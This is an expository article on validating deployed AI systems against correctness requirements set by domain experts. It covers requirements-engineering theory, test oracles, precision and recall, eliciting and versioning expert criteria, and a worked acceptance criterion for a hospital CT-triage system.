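# Validating deployed AI systems against correctness requirements set by domain experts

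## What it means for an AI system to be correct

Validating an AI system means checking that it does what its users need in real use. The standard for correctness usually comes from domain experts outside the team that built the system, people whose professional knowledge qualifies them to judge whether an output is correct. For example, the expert might be a radiologist who reads the same scans as the system, or an analyst who knows what a stolen card looks like in a transaction log. Most of the vocabulary for this work comes from software engineering, and much of the rest comes from statistics, because a system that learned its task from examples will get some cases wrong however well it is built.

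*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) describes a card-fraud filter, now in production, that labels each transaction as legitimate or fraudulent in real time. Missed frauds are expensive, so the business wanted the filter to miss very few. That is a correctness requirement, which states what the outputs must be like to count as right for their intended use. "Very few" is too vague to test, so the stakeholders required the filter to catch at least 98% of the actual frauds in the test set. This is an acceptance criterion, with a measure (the share of frauds caught), a threshold (98%) and the conditions under which it applies.

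To apply the criterion, testers must know which transactions really were fraud. The true label of a transaction is its reference answer, also called ground truth, and inputs paired with their reference answers are reference data. A reference answer can also be a range rather than a single label. The same study covers a system that estimates free cargo space on offshore oil platforms from photographs of the deck. For each photograph, a domain expert worked out by hand the lowest and highest acceptable estimates.

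The deck system also shows why a requirement needs a scope of use, the range of inputs and conditions for which it has to hold. The system's wrong estimates were on images with shadow, fog on the camera, or containers the same colour as the deck floor. These count as failures only if the scope includes those conditions. Someone has to set the scope before the test, because afterwards it is too easy to exclude the conditions in which the system went wrong.

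### Verification, validation and the formula that connects them

Engineers distinguish validation from verification, which checks that a system matches its written specification. A system can pass verification and still be useless. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of a password lock on a door. The requirement is that only authorised people get in. The specification is that the computer unlocks the door when someone enters a valid password. The program may meet this specification while strangers walk in because staff have shared their passwords. The setting also matters. Easterbrook imagines the same lock working well in an office but failing in a care home, where residents who cannot remember their passwords tell them to each other.

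What went wrong with the lock lies in neither the wish nor the program. It lies in an assumption about people. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, has a compact formula that gives such assumptions a place of their own:

D, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition in the world that the stakeholders want to bring about. D is the set of domain assumptions, the facts about the world that hold whether or not anyone builds the machine. S is the specification, which describes how the machine behaves at its boundary with the world, in terms of what it can sense and control. D, S ⊢ R means that D and S entail R, so one must be able to deduce R from them with no further knowledge of the world. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses E, for environment, instead of D. Zave, who developed the framework with Jackson, recalls that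 they began because they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood what requirements were.

In Jackson's lift example, R is that the car comes to the floor where a passenger pressed the button. The controller can only switch a motor and read sensors, so the engineer has to rely on facts about how the lift behaves. With the motor running upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The sensor at a floor turns on when the car is 8.25 inches below it. Once the motor stops, the car coasts up another 8 inches. These facts belong to D, and from them the engineer can write S: set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait for the floor's sensor, and switch it off. The engineer can calculate before the lift is built that the car will stop a quarter of an inch below the floor.

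If a fact in D turns out to be false, the deduction fails even though the program has not changed. *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020) gives a simplified account of a 1993 Lufthansa flight as an example. The requirement was that reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, should be available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. The specification made it available if and only if the system detected pulses from the wheels. The assumptions connecting the two were that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft moves on the runway, and that the sensor gives pulses whenever they turn. The first assumption fails when the tyres skate over standing water, because the aircraft moves but the wheels do not turn. The software then withholds reverse thrust even though it meets its specification.

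Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, use the formula to define both verification and validation. Verification is checking whether the program, on its computer, satisfies S, and validation is checking whether the program, in its environment, brings about R. But Easterbrook counts the step from S to R as part of verification and keeps "validation" for checking whether all the relevant requirements and domain facts have been found. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, apply "verification" to evidence that a trained model will keep meeting its requirements on inputs outside its training data. The experts' role is much the same under any of these definitions. They know what R is, and they know a good deal of D that the developers do not.

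Jackson warns that a requirement can be clear and still impossible to satisfy with the available equipment. Suppose the lift's owner wants a request cancelled whenever the passenger who made it gets out early. No controller can do this, because the lift's sensors cannot distinguish one passenger from another. The remedy is to change the equipment. A fogged camera over a cargo deck may present the same problem. If the edge of the free space is not visible in the image, a better model will not help, and the solution is to clean the lens or narrow the system's scope.

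### Why a system trained from examples has no specification

For the lift, S fits in a sentence, but not every function can be specified so completely. In *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) contrasts a function that computes tax deductions with one that transcribes speech. The description of the tax function names the inputs and points to the relevant part of the tax code, which gives a programmer enough to write the function and a tester enough to check it. For the transcription function, the only description available is "return the text spoken within the audio file", which gives the purpose but does not define which output belongs to which recording, or how many wrong words are too many. Kästner argues that developers turn to machine learning precisely when they do not know how to write down the missing part.

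The fraud filter also lacks a complete specification, S. The requirement R, that fraudulent payments should not go through, is clear enough. Some of the domain assumptions D are easy to state, such as that next month's fraud will resemble the fraud in the training data. But S would have to be a rule that determines whether to raise a flag for every combination of amount, place, frequency and card history. If the company had such a rule, it could have programmed it directly instead of training a filter.

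Lavazza and Morasca explain why D and S do not guarantee R even if we treat the model's trained behaviour as the specification. Developers build the model from the data they own, which is a small part of what the world can produce. Whatever they establish about its behaviour on that data, the model may meet an input outside the data and handle it wrongly. It will usually get some cases within the data wrong too. A fault in a conventional program is a departure from something the developers knew how to do, whereas in a learned system some wrong answers are part of the design, and the developers aim to keep them few.

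How much AI systems differ from ordinary software in this respect is debatable. Kästner concedes that complete, formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too, and that engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable parts. Still, practitioners do seem to find the lack of specifications a problem. Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024) mapped 126 studies in *How mature is requirements engineering for AI-based systems?* and found specification among the most common challenges.

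Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a replacement for the missing specification, S. For a task such as finding the images that contain stop signs, R becomes "return only images that contain stop signs, as well as a human would". S becomes the measures on which people will judge the system, the values they will accept, and enough about the context of use to explain why those values are acceptable. The formula keeps the same form, but people must now measure whether the system meets R because they cannot prove it on paper. Berry openly assumes that, without a full specification, what people do in practice counts as correct. This assumption works well for stop signs, where almost everyone agrees, but is less reliable for tumours, where competent readers differ.

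### The test oracle problem

Measuring correctness requires a way to tell a right output from a wrong one. Software testers call any such procedure a test oracle, and the difficulty of getting one the test oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To judge that answer, the tester must know that century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. That rule is easy to find, but the equivalent knowledge for most programs takes a lot of effort to work out. According to *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), often the only way to know whether an output is right is to redo the system's work by hand or by careful judgement.

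Partial oracles let a tester check outputs without a list of correct answers, for example by requiring that any year the function reports as a leap year be divisible by 4. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues judge such checks against the ground truth, a perfect oracle that always gives the right verdict but is out of reach in all but trivial cases. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. The divide-by-4 check is complete because it never rejects a correct answer, but unsound because it would accept a function that calls 1900 a leap year. Barr and colleagues observe that when specifications and partial checks are exhausted, the last source of oracle information is a person who knows the norms of the field.

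Some learned systems do not have this problem. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tests a language model that answers questions about a formal model of a decision problem. A separate program can compute the exact answer to each question, so marking is automatic. No such program exists for photographs of a cargo deck, so the oracle was the expert who calculated the acceptable range for each image.

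Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one could cite to defend any given verdict. They reviewed 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles for conventional software, and just over half reached their verdicts without a specification. The same question applies to AI systems under test. An expert's calculation can support a verdict on the deck estimates, but if a language model marks the outputs without expert criteria, the only support for its verdicts is whatever it learned in training.

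### Counting right and wrong answers

When checked against reference answers, a yes-or-no system can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Albertini and colleagues report all four counts for the fraud filter, where "positive" means that the filter flagged the transaction.

| | Flagged as fraud | Passed as legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually fraud | 8,951 (true positives) | 82 (false negatives) | 9,033 |
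| Actually legitimate | 10,365 (false positives) | 109,269,288 (true negatives) | 109,279,653 |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 99.990%.
- Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of actual frauds that the filter flags: 8,951 of 9,033, or 99.1%.
- Specificity is the share of legitimate transactions that the filter passes, about 99.991%.
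- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate transactions that the filter flags, about 0.009%. It and specificity always add up to 100%.
- Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are actually fraud: 8,951 of 19,316, or 46.3%.

Accuracy is nearly useless for judging this filter. The filter made 10,447 mistakes, but one that never flagged anything would make only 9,033, one for each fraud. It would therefore score slightly higher on accuracy while catching no fraud. Recall alone is also inadequate, because a filter that flagged every transaction would reach 100% recall and meet the 98% criterion. A recall criterion therefore needs to be combined with a limit on false alarms.

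Another reason to treat precision with care is that it depends on how common fraud is as well as on the filter. In this data, about one transaction in 12,000 is fraudulent. If fraud were ten times as common and the filter kept the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would rise from 46% to about 90%. A precision figure measured at one bank or hospital may therefore not hold at another.

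Is 46% good enough? The number cannot settle it. Berry works through an imaginary system that searches 1,000 images, 200 of which contain stop signs, and returns 400 images, 190 of them correctly. Its recall is 95% and its precision 47.5%. If the purpose is to collect training pictures, people can weed out the false finds, and looking through 400 images beats looking through 1,000. Put the same system in a self-driving car and more than half of its stop-sign detections would be false, with drivers behind running into a car that brakes for nothing. The counts are identical and the verdicts opposite. (Even the first use is less comfortable than Berry suggests. He wants recall to match what people achieve, which he guesses is about 99%, and weeding out false finds cannot recover the ten signs the system missed.)

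Many classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses a cut-off to turn it into a yes or no. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well the scores rank cases, regardless of the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

All of these measures depend on someone having already decided what counts as fraud and which transactions were fraud. When that person is a domain expert, obtaining those decisions is harder than the arithmetic. Experts cannot state everything they know. A surveyor may recognise dangerous corrosion at a glance but struggle to list the signs. Experts state their requirements in the language of their trade, and turning these into tests forces choices that ordinary conversation leaves open. In Jackson's example, a developer of airline software has to decide whether the seemingly plain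 word "flight" includes a cancelled flight. Reference answers are also scarce, since each may take an expert's time and a second expert may not give the same one. The deck system had only 42 images, while the fraud filter had more than a hundred million labelled transactions.

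## Finding out what domain experts count as correct

Developers can learn what domain experts know but cannot readily state by interviewing them, watching them work, showing them early outputs, collecting good and bad examples, and naming someone to settle disputed questions. Interviews are a sensible start because they need only the expert's time, but they are rarely enough.

A requirement can be reasonable but too vague for a developer to test. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners who work on machine learning for cars, telecoms networks and similar critical systems. One team had agreed to collect data under "varying weather conditions", but its developer was unsure what that meant. Another practitioner wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness,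 rain or snow. Even a requirement that images contain a road didn't specify which properties of the road mattered.

Experts give more precise answers about a concrete task. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) described tasks for a language model, such as recommending a breakfast cereal, to five dietitians and five maths teachers. They asked these experts what a good answer should contain before showing them any output. The experts spent about ten minutes on each task, and some of their criteria were precise enough to test. One dietitian wanted cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of both fibre and protein.

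But at this stage experts can only list the problems that come to mind. In a weight-loss task, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling only after reading an output that recommended them. She presumably disapproved of both all along, but nothing had prompted her to say so.

### Watching experts work

Observation can reveal things that experts do not think to mention, although people may behave differently when they know someone is watching. *Towards Requirements Engineering for RAG Systems* (Sporsem and Ulfsnes, 2025) combined observation with interviews at Marcomp, a company that checks whether ships comply with international rules. Ships need its certificates to get insurance and to operate internationally. Marcomp also runs a helpdesk where about 60 case handlers answer hundreds of customer questions a day.

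In 2023 managers and data scientists at Marcomp decided to build a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system. Such a system searches stored documents for material that resembles the question and passes it to a language model, which drafts a reply. The documents were 500,000 answers that case handlers had written over 15 years, and the planners assumed these contained the knowledge needed to answer new questions.

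The researchers spent three full days with each of four case handlers. They watched the handlers call surveyors who had inspected the ship in question and consult colleagues who had dealt with similar cases. Much of what the handlers learned this way was not in any computer system. The planners' assumption was one of the domain assumptions, D in the formula D, S ⊢ R, and it was wrong before anyone built the system.

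It was also wrong because the rules change. When a new rule takes effect, the old answers on that subject may become incorrect, and the store has no new ones to replace them. One handler read a generated reply, saw that it would have been a good answer a few years earlier, and deleted it. The data scientists tried adding the rulebook to the store, but the rules were so similar that a question about passenger ships brought back rules for container ships. They then gave the handlers filters, so that if a rule changed in 2018, a handler could exclude every answer from before that year. Later filters covered the ship's type, age and flag.

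The filters supply the missing context, but the handler has to know which ones to set. According to Marcomp's data architect, that takes many years of experience. This is a problem for junior handlers, who had been the most enthusiastic about the system and had hoped it would make up for their inexperience.

Filters could not ensure that replies followed the industry's interpretation of the rules. Companies like Marcomp agree on this interpretation with each other and with regulators, and a company that departs from it could lose its authority to issue certificates. The researchers watched a handler receive a question whose literal answer would have favoured the captain. She recognised the motive behind it and wrote a reply that upheld the industry's interpretation. A generated reply could therefore be fluent and faithful to the text of the rule but still wrong by the industry's standard.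 Marcomp addressed this by having a handler check every reply before sending it. Sporsem and Ulfsnes had not yet measured whether the system helps.

### Showing experts early outputs

Marcomp's data scientists deliberately released an imperfect version because they needed to see how handlers reacted to learn which context was missing. They worried that a poor first version would lead users to dismiss the system. The handlers were disappointed after the excitement over ChatGPT, and one compared the system to a toddler.

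Brazil's government provides a longer record of requirements that emerged this way. Its national participation platform had collected over 60,000 proposals from citizens by March 2026, too many for officials to read and sort by hand. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) examines the development of a system to classify these proposals by theme. The team that maintained the platform proposed using AI. The government body that owned the platform had not asked for it but approved.

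The study covers 15 months, from January 2025 to March 2026. The team had no requirements document, so the researchers inferred the requirements from 43 project artifacts, which included issue tracker entries, code changes, notebooks, presentations and meeting notes. They then interviewed six people from the project. The researchers counted as a requirement any condition the system had to meet for people to accept, integrate or use it, whether or not anyone had written it down. They found 95 requirements and criteria, of which only 38 (40%) were formalized, even though an explicit statement in an issue or a meeting note was enough to count as formalized.

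| Kind | Reconstructed | Formalized |
|---|---|---|
| Functional requirements: what the system does | 21 | 13 |
| Non-functional requirements: its qualities and constraints | 12 | 6 |
| Acceptance criteria: when an output or deliverable is acceptable | 23 | 13 |
| Evaluation criteria: how to assess the system | 22 | 6 |
| Success criteria: what makes the project worthwhile | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 38 |

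("Acceptance criteria" has a looser sense here than a measure with a threshold and conditions.)

The project had no record of any of the 17 success criteria and no agreed threshold for accepting the classifier. A political scientist on the team expected "a high hit rate" but conceded that nobody had defined one. The developers could report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, but it meant little to the stakeholders. Domain experts preferred to look at examples and judge whether each proposal belonged to its theme. After one such review they said the classification was "still very far off", so the developers knew they had to keep working but not how much improvement was needed. Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence that anyone checked whether the classification was useful to the officials.

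Some requirements emerged when people saw results. Officials would have struggled to digest the themes from an early version, which helped persuade the team to use a fixed set of categories. When the interviewer showed the government body's former director a table of classified proposals, the director asked whether each proposal could have only one label. The director thought almost every proposal involved several policies. The director had apparently raised the point before, and the interviewer may have influenced the reaction, but the table made it possible to discuss the requirement using real cases.

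The first author, an engineer on the AI team since January 2025, conducted all six interviews and sorted the artifacts alone, although a second author reviewed the coding of the interviews. This insider position gave the researchers access that outsiders seldom get. It also makes the 40% figure less certain, because someone else might have divided the same material into 70 requirements or 120. The zero for success criteria does not depend on how the requirements are divided, but the researchers had no documents from the government side, which may have contained some of the criteria.

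Ferreira and colleagues suggest adding a "requirement revealed" field to every experiment report to catch such requirements as they appear. They also recommend that developers and experts agree early on how the experts will review samples and what result counts as a pass.

### Collecting good and bad examples

Domain experts can often write a good answer even when they cannot define one. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week study of a university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team wanted examples of good advice from the university's teaching consultants. It could not record real consultations, because recording might have discouraged lecturers from speaking freely. Staged conversations with four volunteers produced too little material, and the transcripts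 needed heavy editing. The team then built a program that played a lecturer with a problem. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, typed replies to it at their own pace and produced over 130 dialogues.

A good example does not show which of its features matter. In another part of the Brazilian project, a prototype built on commercial models sorted proposals for the national Climate Plan into themes. The ministry agreed with the themes, and the team then used them as the standard for its own models. Ferreira and colleagues call this specification by example, though only one interviewee described it. The ministry might have liked the number of themes, their names or the way they grouped the proposals, and a developer who has only the approved output cannot tell which.

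Bad examples help to fill this gap if the expert explains what is wrong with them. One maths teacher in the study with the dietitians wanted a hint to stop after the first step, because the student does not need the later steps until the first is done. The developer can turn that reason into a rule for other hints. A developer who saw only a good hint might have concluded just that hints should be short.

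Examples can also go out of date. Marcomp's 500,000 past answers were in effect good examples, but some became bad ones when the rules changed. It is therefore worth recording the date, the reason for the verdict and the expert's name with each example.

### Naming an owner for disputed questions

More examples help little when experts disagree about the right answer. The Brazilian team had this problem with the categories it needed to label proposals, train a classifier and judge the results. Nobody had clear authority to decide what the categories should be. A draft list passed between the government body, the technical team and the moderators, and when it seemed almost finished, someone rejected it as not at all what was wanted "from a business point of view".

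The team judged whether themes were correct against a government taxonomy, the Controlled Vocabulary of Electronic Government (VCGE, its Portuguese initials), which lists subject terms that agencies across the federal administration use. The team had first used it as a point of comparison, and later adapted it to provide the classifier's categories. Interviewees defended it because it covered any topic, officials already knew its terms, and the team could point to an official source for the themes. Few argued that it was especially good. The former director of the government body called it only the best one available at the time and complained that it used the administration's language instead of the citizen's. Ferreira and colleagues found no sign that anyone had tested the categories with the citizens who wrote the proposals.

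The taxonomy helped by making the project testable, but this meant treating the official themes as correct without establishing whether they were right. The researchers recommend naming an owner for the vocabulary before modelling starts. An owner could at least have asked whether the official themes suited the proposals.

Gren and Dobslaw (2026), in *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, go much further and put domain experts in charge of quality throughout. Their framework has four stages:

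1. Specification. Experts set the scope and the standards of quality, and each area of knowledge gets named experts who remain accountable for it.
2. Knowledge foundation. Experts check and update the documents on which the system will draw.
3. Validation. An AI system proposes test cases and the experts correct and extend them, over three to five rounds of refinement.
4. Production monitoring. Experts keep checking outputs after release, and new problems become new test cases.

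Experts hold "ultimate authority" over quality in their own field, and technical staff cannot overrule them on whether an answer is correct. The argument for this is that experts see faults that developers cannot. In human resources, for instance, experts might insist that the system never give certain interpretations, even accurate ones, without advising the employee to consult a specialist. A developer who checked only for accuracy would pass an answer that lacked that advice.

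The evidence for the framework is limited. Gren and Dobslaw draw on their own experience and mention early tests, but report no controlled test and give no data for the three to five rounds. Some of their examples are hypothetical.

The framework also needs a lot of expert time, and Gren and Dobslaw admit that it increases experts' work before reducing it. The chatbot team could hold only three 90-minute workshops on its criteria, with two paid experts in each, for a total of nine expert-hours. When it then asked experts to rate the chatbot's replies, they had to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied, and justify each score. Szymanski and colleagues report that this was so tedious that the developers took over the rating. Experts who formally have the final say can lose it this way because they are absent when someone has to decide.

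Final authority is also harder to assign when the experts disagree. Gren and Dobslaw found that validation often brought out conflicting interpretations of company policy among senior experts. They propose a single owner or, failing that, a process that forces the experts to agree before the project continues. That seems reasonable for company policy, because the organisation is entitled to decide what its own rules mean. It works less well where the correct answer does not depend on anyone's decision, as when two radiologists read the same scan differently. At Marcomp, the authority lay with industry forums outside the company, so an owner inside the company could report the agreed interpretation but not change it.

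### Criteria drift

Even a single expert with full authority may change their standard over time. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for the way people change their criteria as they grade outputs. In the study, nine practitioners used a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade outputs as good or bad, and then builds automatic checks to match the grades. They judged how well a language model had extracted named entities, such as brands, from 100 tweets.

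The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered their criteria by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, at first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of the two also admitted to marking outputs as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

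Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fix criteria completely before grading outputs. This is a strong conclusion to draw from sessions of about an hour with nine software practitioners, most of whom were grading a task the researchers had given them. People new to a task will learn what matters as they go. The researchers considered whether criteria would settle with more time, and doubted it. They compared their participants to teachers, who revise their marking schemes as they meet new mistakes, and to judges, whose standards are never quite final. These comparisons are plausible, but the experiment could not test them.

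The dietitians and maths teachers are a better test, because they had years of experience with the subject. They drifted too, and on average wrote slightly more criteria after seeing outputs than before. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand until they had read outputs, and then averaged 4.2 each. But their first lists already contained much of their specialist knowledge, such as the limits on sugar. An early interview with experts may therefore capture much of the substance but miss most criteria about presentation. With only ten experts, this conclusion is tentative.

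Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether researchers' judgments drift over weeks. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate several research ideas in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that one idea would appear in both. The two ratings of the repeated idea agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 (1 would be perfect agreement). The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, but this could have been due to chance. The weight that researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not detectably change.

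"Drift" may be the wrong word for this result, because it suggests movement in some direction, and the data mostly show people who score inconsistently while caring about the same things. The practical warning still holds. Zhang and colleagues tuned a system to the first round of ratings, and the ideas it selected scored 0.29 points higher in the second round. But the repeated idea had risen by more than that, even though it was unchanged. After they corrected for each rater's shift, the gain disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest real improvement.

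### Discovery or moving the goalposts?

Requirements that experts add or change late are suspect. If experts relax a criterion after seeing the outputs, the system's score rises even though the system hasn't improved. If they keep adding criteria, the developers can never finish. Szymanski and colleagues also worry that criteria may come to fit the particular outputs people happened to see. In their study, a dietitian saw an output that opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, then wrote that an answer should say right away whether the food is an ideal choice. Her criterion may reflect good practice or just her liking for that answer.

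*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) treats a failure as evidence that something is wrong with the requirement, the domain assumptions or the specification, and distinguishes three repairs. Developers can change the system and keep the requirement, refine the requirement to capture more exactly what stakeholders need, or spell out an assumption about the conditions of use, which may narrow the scope. In the paper's simulated self-driving car, failures to brake for a child fell within the intended conditions, while a failure in extreme fog showed that nobody had set the limits of those conditions properly.

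Marcomp's year filter changed the system. Following the industry's interpretation refined the requirement and made it harder to meet. Narrowing the scope after a failure is the easiest repair to abuse.

The reason for changing a criterion is usually the best guide to whether the change is legitimate. The dietitian who ruled out the paleo diet would presumably have objected just as much if a colleague had recommended it. Her reason comes from dietetics, and the output only reminded her of it. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns is more doubtful, because the only reason Shankar and colleagues give is how the outputs looked. It could still be justified if a few stray words do no harm to whoever uses the list, since the original criterion would then have been too strict from the start, but someone should have to argue for that.

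Szymanski and colleagues recommend collecting experts' criteria before showing them any output, then having them review outputs slowly for errors and omissions instead of scoring them quickly. They have not tested this procedure in a working project. The procedure produces two lists of criteria, so anyone can later see which criteria came from the experts' knowledge alone and which appeared only after they saw the system's output.

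Versioned criteria extend this record to the whole project. Each version has a date, and each change comes with a reason, the output that prompted it and the name of the person who approved it. After a change, the graders mark the earlier outputs again under the new version. Suppose an old system passes on 70 of 100 cases under version 1, and a new system passes on 85 under version 2. If the old system's outputs pass on 83 under version 2, the new system accounts for only 2 of the 15 additional passes, and the looser criteria account for the other 13.

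Regrading assumes that graders are consistent, which the Duke study gives reason to doubt. Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items in every round. If the grades for unchanged outputs change while the written criteria stay the same, the graders are applying the criteria differently, and the team should not attribute that change to the system.

Versioning makes changes visible but does not prevent experts from fitting the criteria to the outputs in front of them. Holding back a test set prevents this. The team divides its cases into a working set, which experts may study freely while they develop the criteria, and a test set, whose outputs nobody sees until the criteria are final. Criteria that merely suit the working outputs then give the system no special advantage on the test. Holding back cases leaves fewer for developing the criteria, which is a serious drawback for a project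 like the cargo-deck system, which has only 42 images.

The test set may reveal a requirement that everyone had missed. For example, a diet adviser might pass every criterion and yet recommend something dangerous that nobody had thought to forbid. The team should still report the result under the criteria it fixed before the test. It should then add the missing requirement to the next version of the criteria and collect new cases for the next test, since the experts have now seen the old ones. It doesn't have to release the system in the meantime.

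## Writing a requirement as a measure, a threshold and a scope

Domain experts tend to state requirements as they would to a colleague. Suppose a hospital plans to buy a system that reads CT scans of the head (cross-sectional X-ray images) and moves the urgent ones to the front of the radiologists' queue. The head of radiology tells the supplier that "the system must not miss many urgent cases". Her colleagues would agree, but a tester could not say whether a system passes. Lavazza and Morasca object to requirements such as "the application must be reliable" for the same reason.

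To turn her sentence into an acceptance criterion, the hospital must decide what to count, which measure to use, where to set the threshold, which scans are in scope, which subgroups need their own threshold, how sure it wants to be, and what happens if the system fails. The hospital and its figures are invented, but the same decisions come up in other fields.

### From the expert's sentence to a test

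"Cases" could mean patients, scans or individual bleeds, and the choice changes the result. Suppose 50 patients had one urgent scan each and another 50 had two, and the system missed nine of the 150 scans, or 6%. If each missed scan belonged to a patient whose other scan the system flagged, it missed no patients. If the nine were their patients' only scans, it missed 9% of the patients. The hospital decides to count scans, because its radiologists work through the queue scan by scan.

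"Urgent" and "miss" need definitions too. The radiologists call a scan urgent if it shows something a doctor should act on within an hour. They count an urgent scan as missed if the system has not moved it to the front of the queue within five minutes. This includes scans on which the system crashes or gives no answer. If testers left those out, a system could raise its score by refusing difficult scans.

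"Not many" misses could mean a small share of the urgent scans or a small share of the scans left in the ordinary queue. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans are urgent, and the system flags 45 of them along with 95 others. It has missed 10% of the urgent scans, but about 0.6% of the 860 scans left in the ordinary queue are urgent, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure instead. The head of radiology is thinking about the patients with bleeds, so the right measure is recall, the share of urgent scans that the system flags, which here is 90%. The hospital sets the threshold at 95%, for reasons explained later.

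The scope is adults whose first scan comes from the emergency department, on any of the hospital's three scanners. It excludes patients who have recently had brain surgery, since some blood on their scans is normal. Staff can check age, department and surgical history before anyone looks at the scan. A scope limited to "clearly visible bleeds" would be useless in practice, because someone would have to read each scan before staff knew whether the system could be used on it.

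The radiologists also name groups of patients they worry about. They want recall of at least 90% on each scanner, among patients over 80, and for small bleeds, which are easy to overlook.

Then there is chance. A system that truly finds 95% of urgent scans will score above 95% on some test sets and below it on others. Lavazza and Morasca consider it unrealistic to demand that a system meet its requirements on every possible test set. They suggest stating the requirement as an average with a standard deviation, or as a probability of meeting the threshold. The hospital uses a confidence interval and requires its lower end to be at least 95%. A system that misses 5 of 200 urgent scans has a measured recall of 97.5%, but the 95% interval runs from 94.3% to 98.9%, so it fails. One that misses 10 of 400 has the same recall and an interval from 95.5% to 98.6%, so it passes. The demand for confidence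 therefore also determines how many reference answers the hospital must pay for. (Albertini and colleagues use a capability index instead, which relates a system's margin over the threshold to the spread of its results.)

Finally, the hospital writes down what it will do if the system fails, before anyone has a result to defend. If the system fails overall, the hospital will not use it. If it fails only for patients over 80, staff can put those patients' scans at the front of the queue by default. That remedy does not work for small bleeds, because nobody knows in advance which scans contain them, so the hospital will also not use the system if it fails on small bleeds.

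The head of radiology's sentence now reads:

> The test uses consecutive first head scans of adults from the emergency department, taken on the hospital's three scanners. It excludes patients who had brain surgery in the past 90 days. Within five minutes, the system must move at least 95% of urgent scans (its recall), and at most 15% of the others, to the front of the queue. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for recall must also be at least 95%. Measured recall must be at least 90% on each scanner, for patients over 80, and for small bleeds. If the system fails only for patients over 80, staff will move those patients' scans to the front themselves. After any other failure, the hospital will not use the system.

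The rewritten requirement is much longer than the radiologist's original sentence, and she may find it ugly. She should still read and approve it, because each clause specifies something that her sentence left the supplier to decide.

### Why one measure is seldom enough

Without the 15% limit on false positives, a system could reach perfect recall by moving every scan to the front of the queue. The limit should depend on how many false alarms the staff can handle. If the hospital takes 200 scans a day and 10 are urgent, a false positive rate of 15% means about 28 false alarms a day. At 60% there would be 114, and the system would be moving most scans to the front.

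Some teams merge the two measures into one, usually the F1 score. This hides the trade-off between missed scans and false alarms, which is what the experts most need to decide. A system with 95% recall and 50% precision has an F1 score of about 0.66, and so does one with 50% recall and 95% precision. But the first misses one urgent scan in 20, while the second misses half. Radiologists would not consider the two equally good, so it is safer to set separate limits on recall and false alarms.

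An average can also hide a group for which the system works badly. The system that passed above missed 10 of 400 urgent scans, an overall recall of 97.5%. Suppose 40 of the 400 showed small bleeds and nine of the 10 misses were among them. Recall is then 99.7% for the larger bleeds but 77.5% for the small ones.

Testing a threshold for a subgroup requires enough cases from that subgroup. With 40 small bleeds, the 95% interval around the measured recall of 77.5% runs from about 62% to 88%. This is enough to conclude that the system falls short of 90%, but showing with the same confidence that a better system meets the threshold would take far more scans. The hospital therefore requires only *measured* recall of 90% in each subgroup, which is weaker evidence than it requires overall.

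Adding more subgroups also raises the chance of failing a system that is good enough. If each test has a 5% chance of failing such a system, at least one of ten independent tests will fail it about 40% of the time. The experts should therefore choose a few groups where they have reason to expect trouble or where errors would do most harm, and name them before the test. Otherwise a supplier or a critic can search for groups whose results support their view of the system.

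### Acceptance ranges

Counting right and wrong answers works for urgent scans because each scan is either urgent or not, but many outputs are quantities with no single right value. For example, the free space on a cargo deck depends on whether one counts the gaps between containers, and two competent people will give slightly different figures. The expert in the deck study therefore set ranges.

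The criterion then applies to the share of estimates that fall inside their ranges. If the expert's range for a photograph is 30% to 38% free, an estimate of 36% passes and one of 41% fails. The expert can set a narrow range when a photograph is clear and a wide one when it is not, whereas a fixed tolerance such as "within five percentage points" is the same for every photograph.

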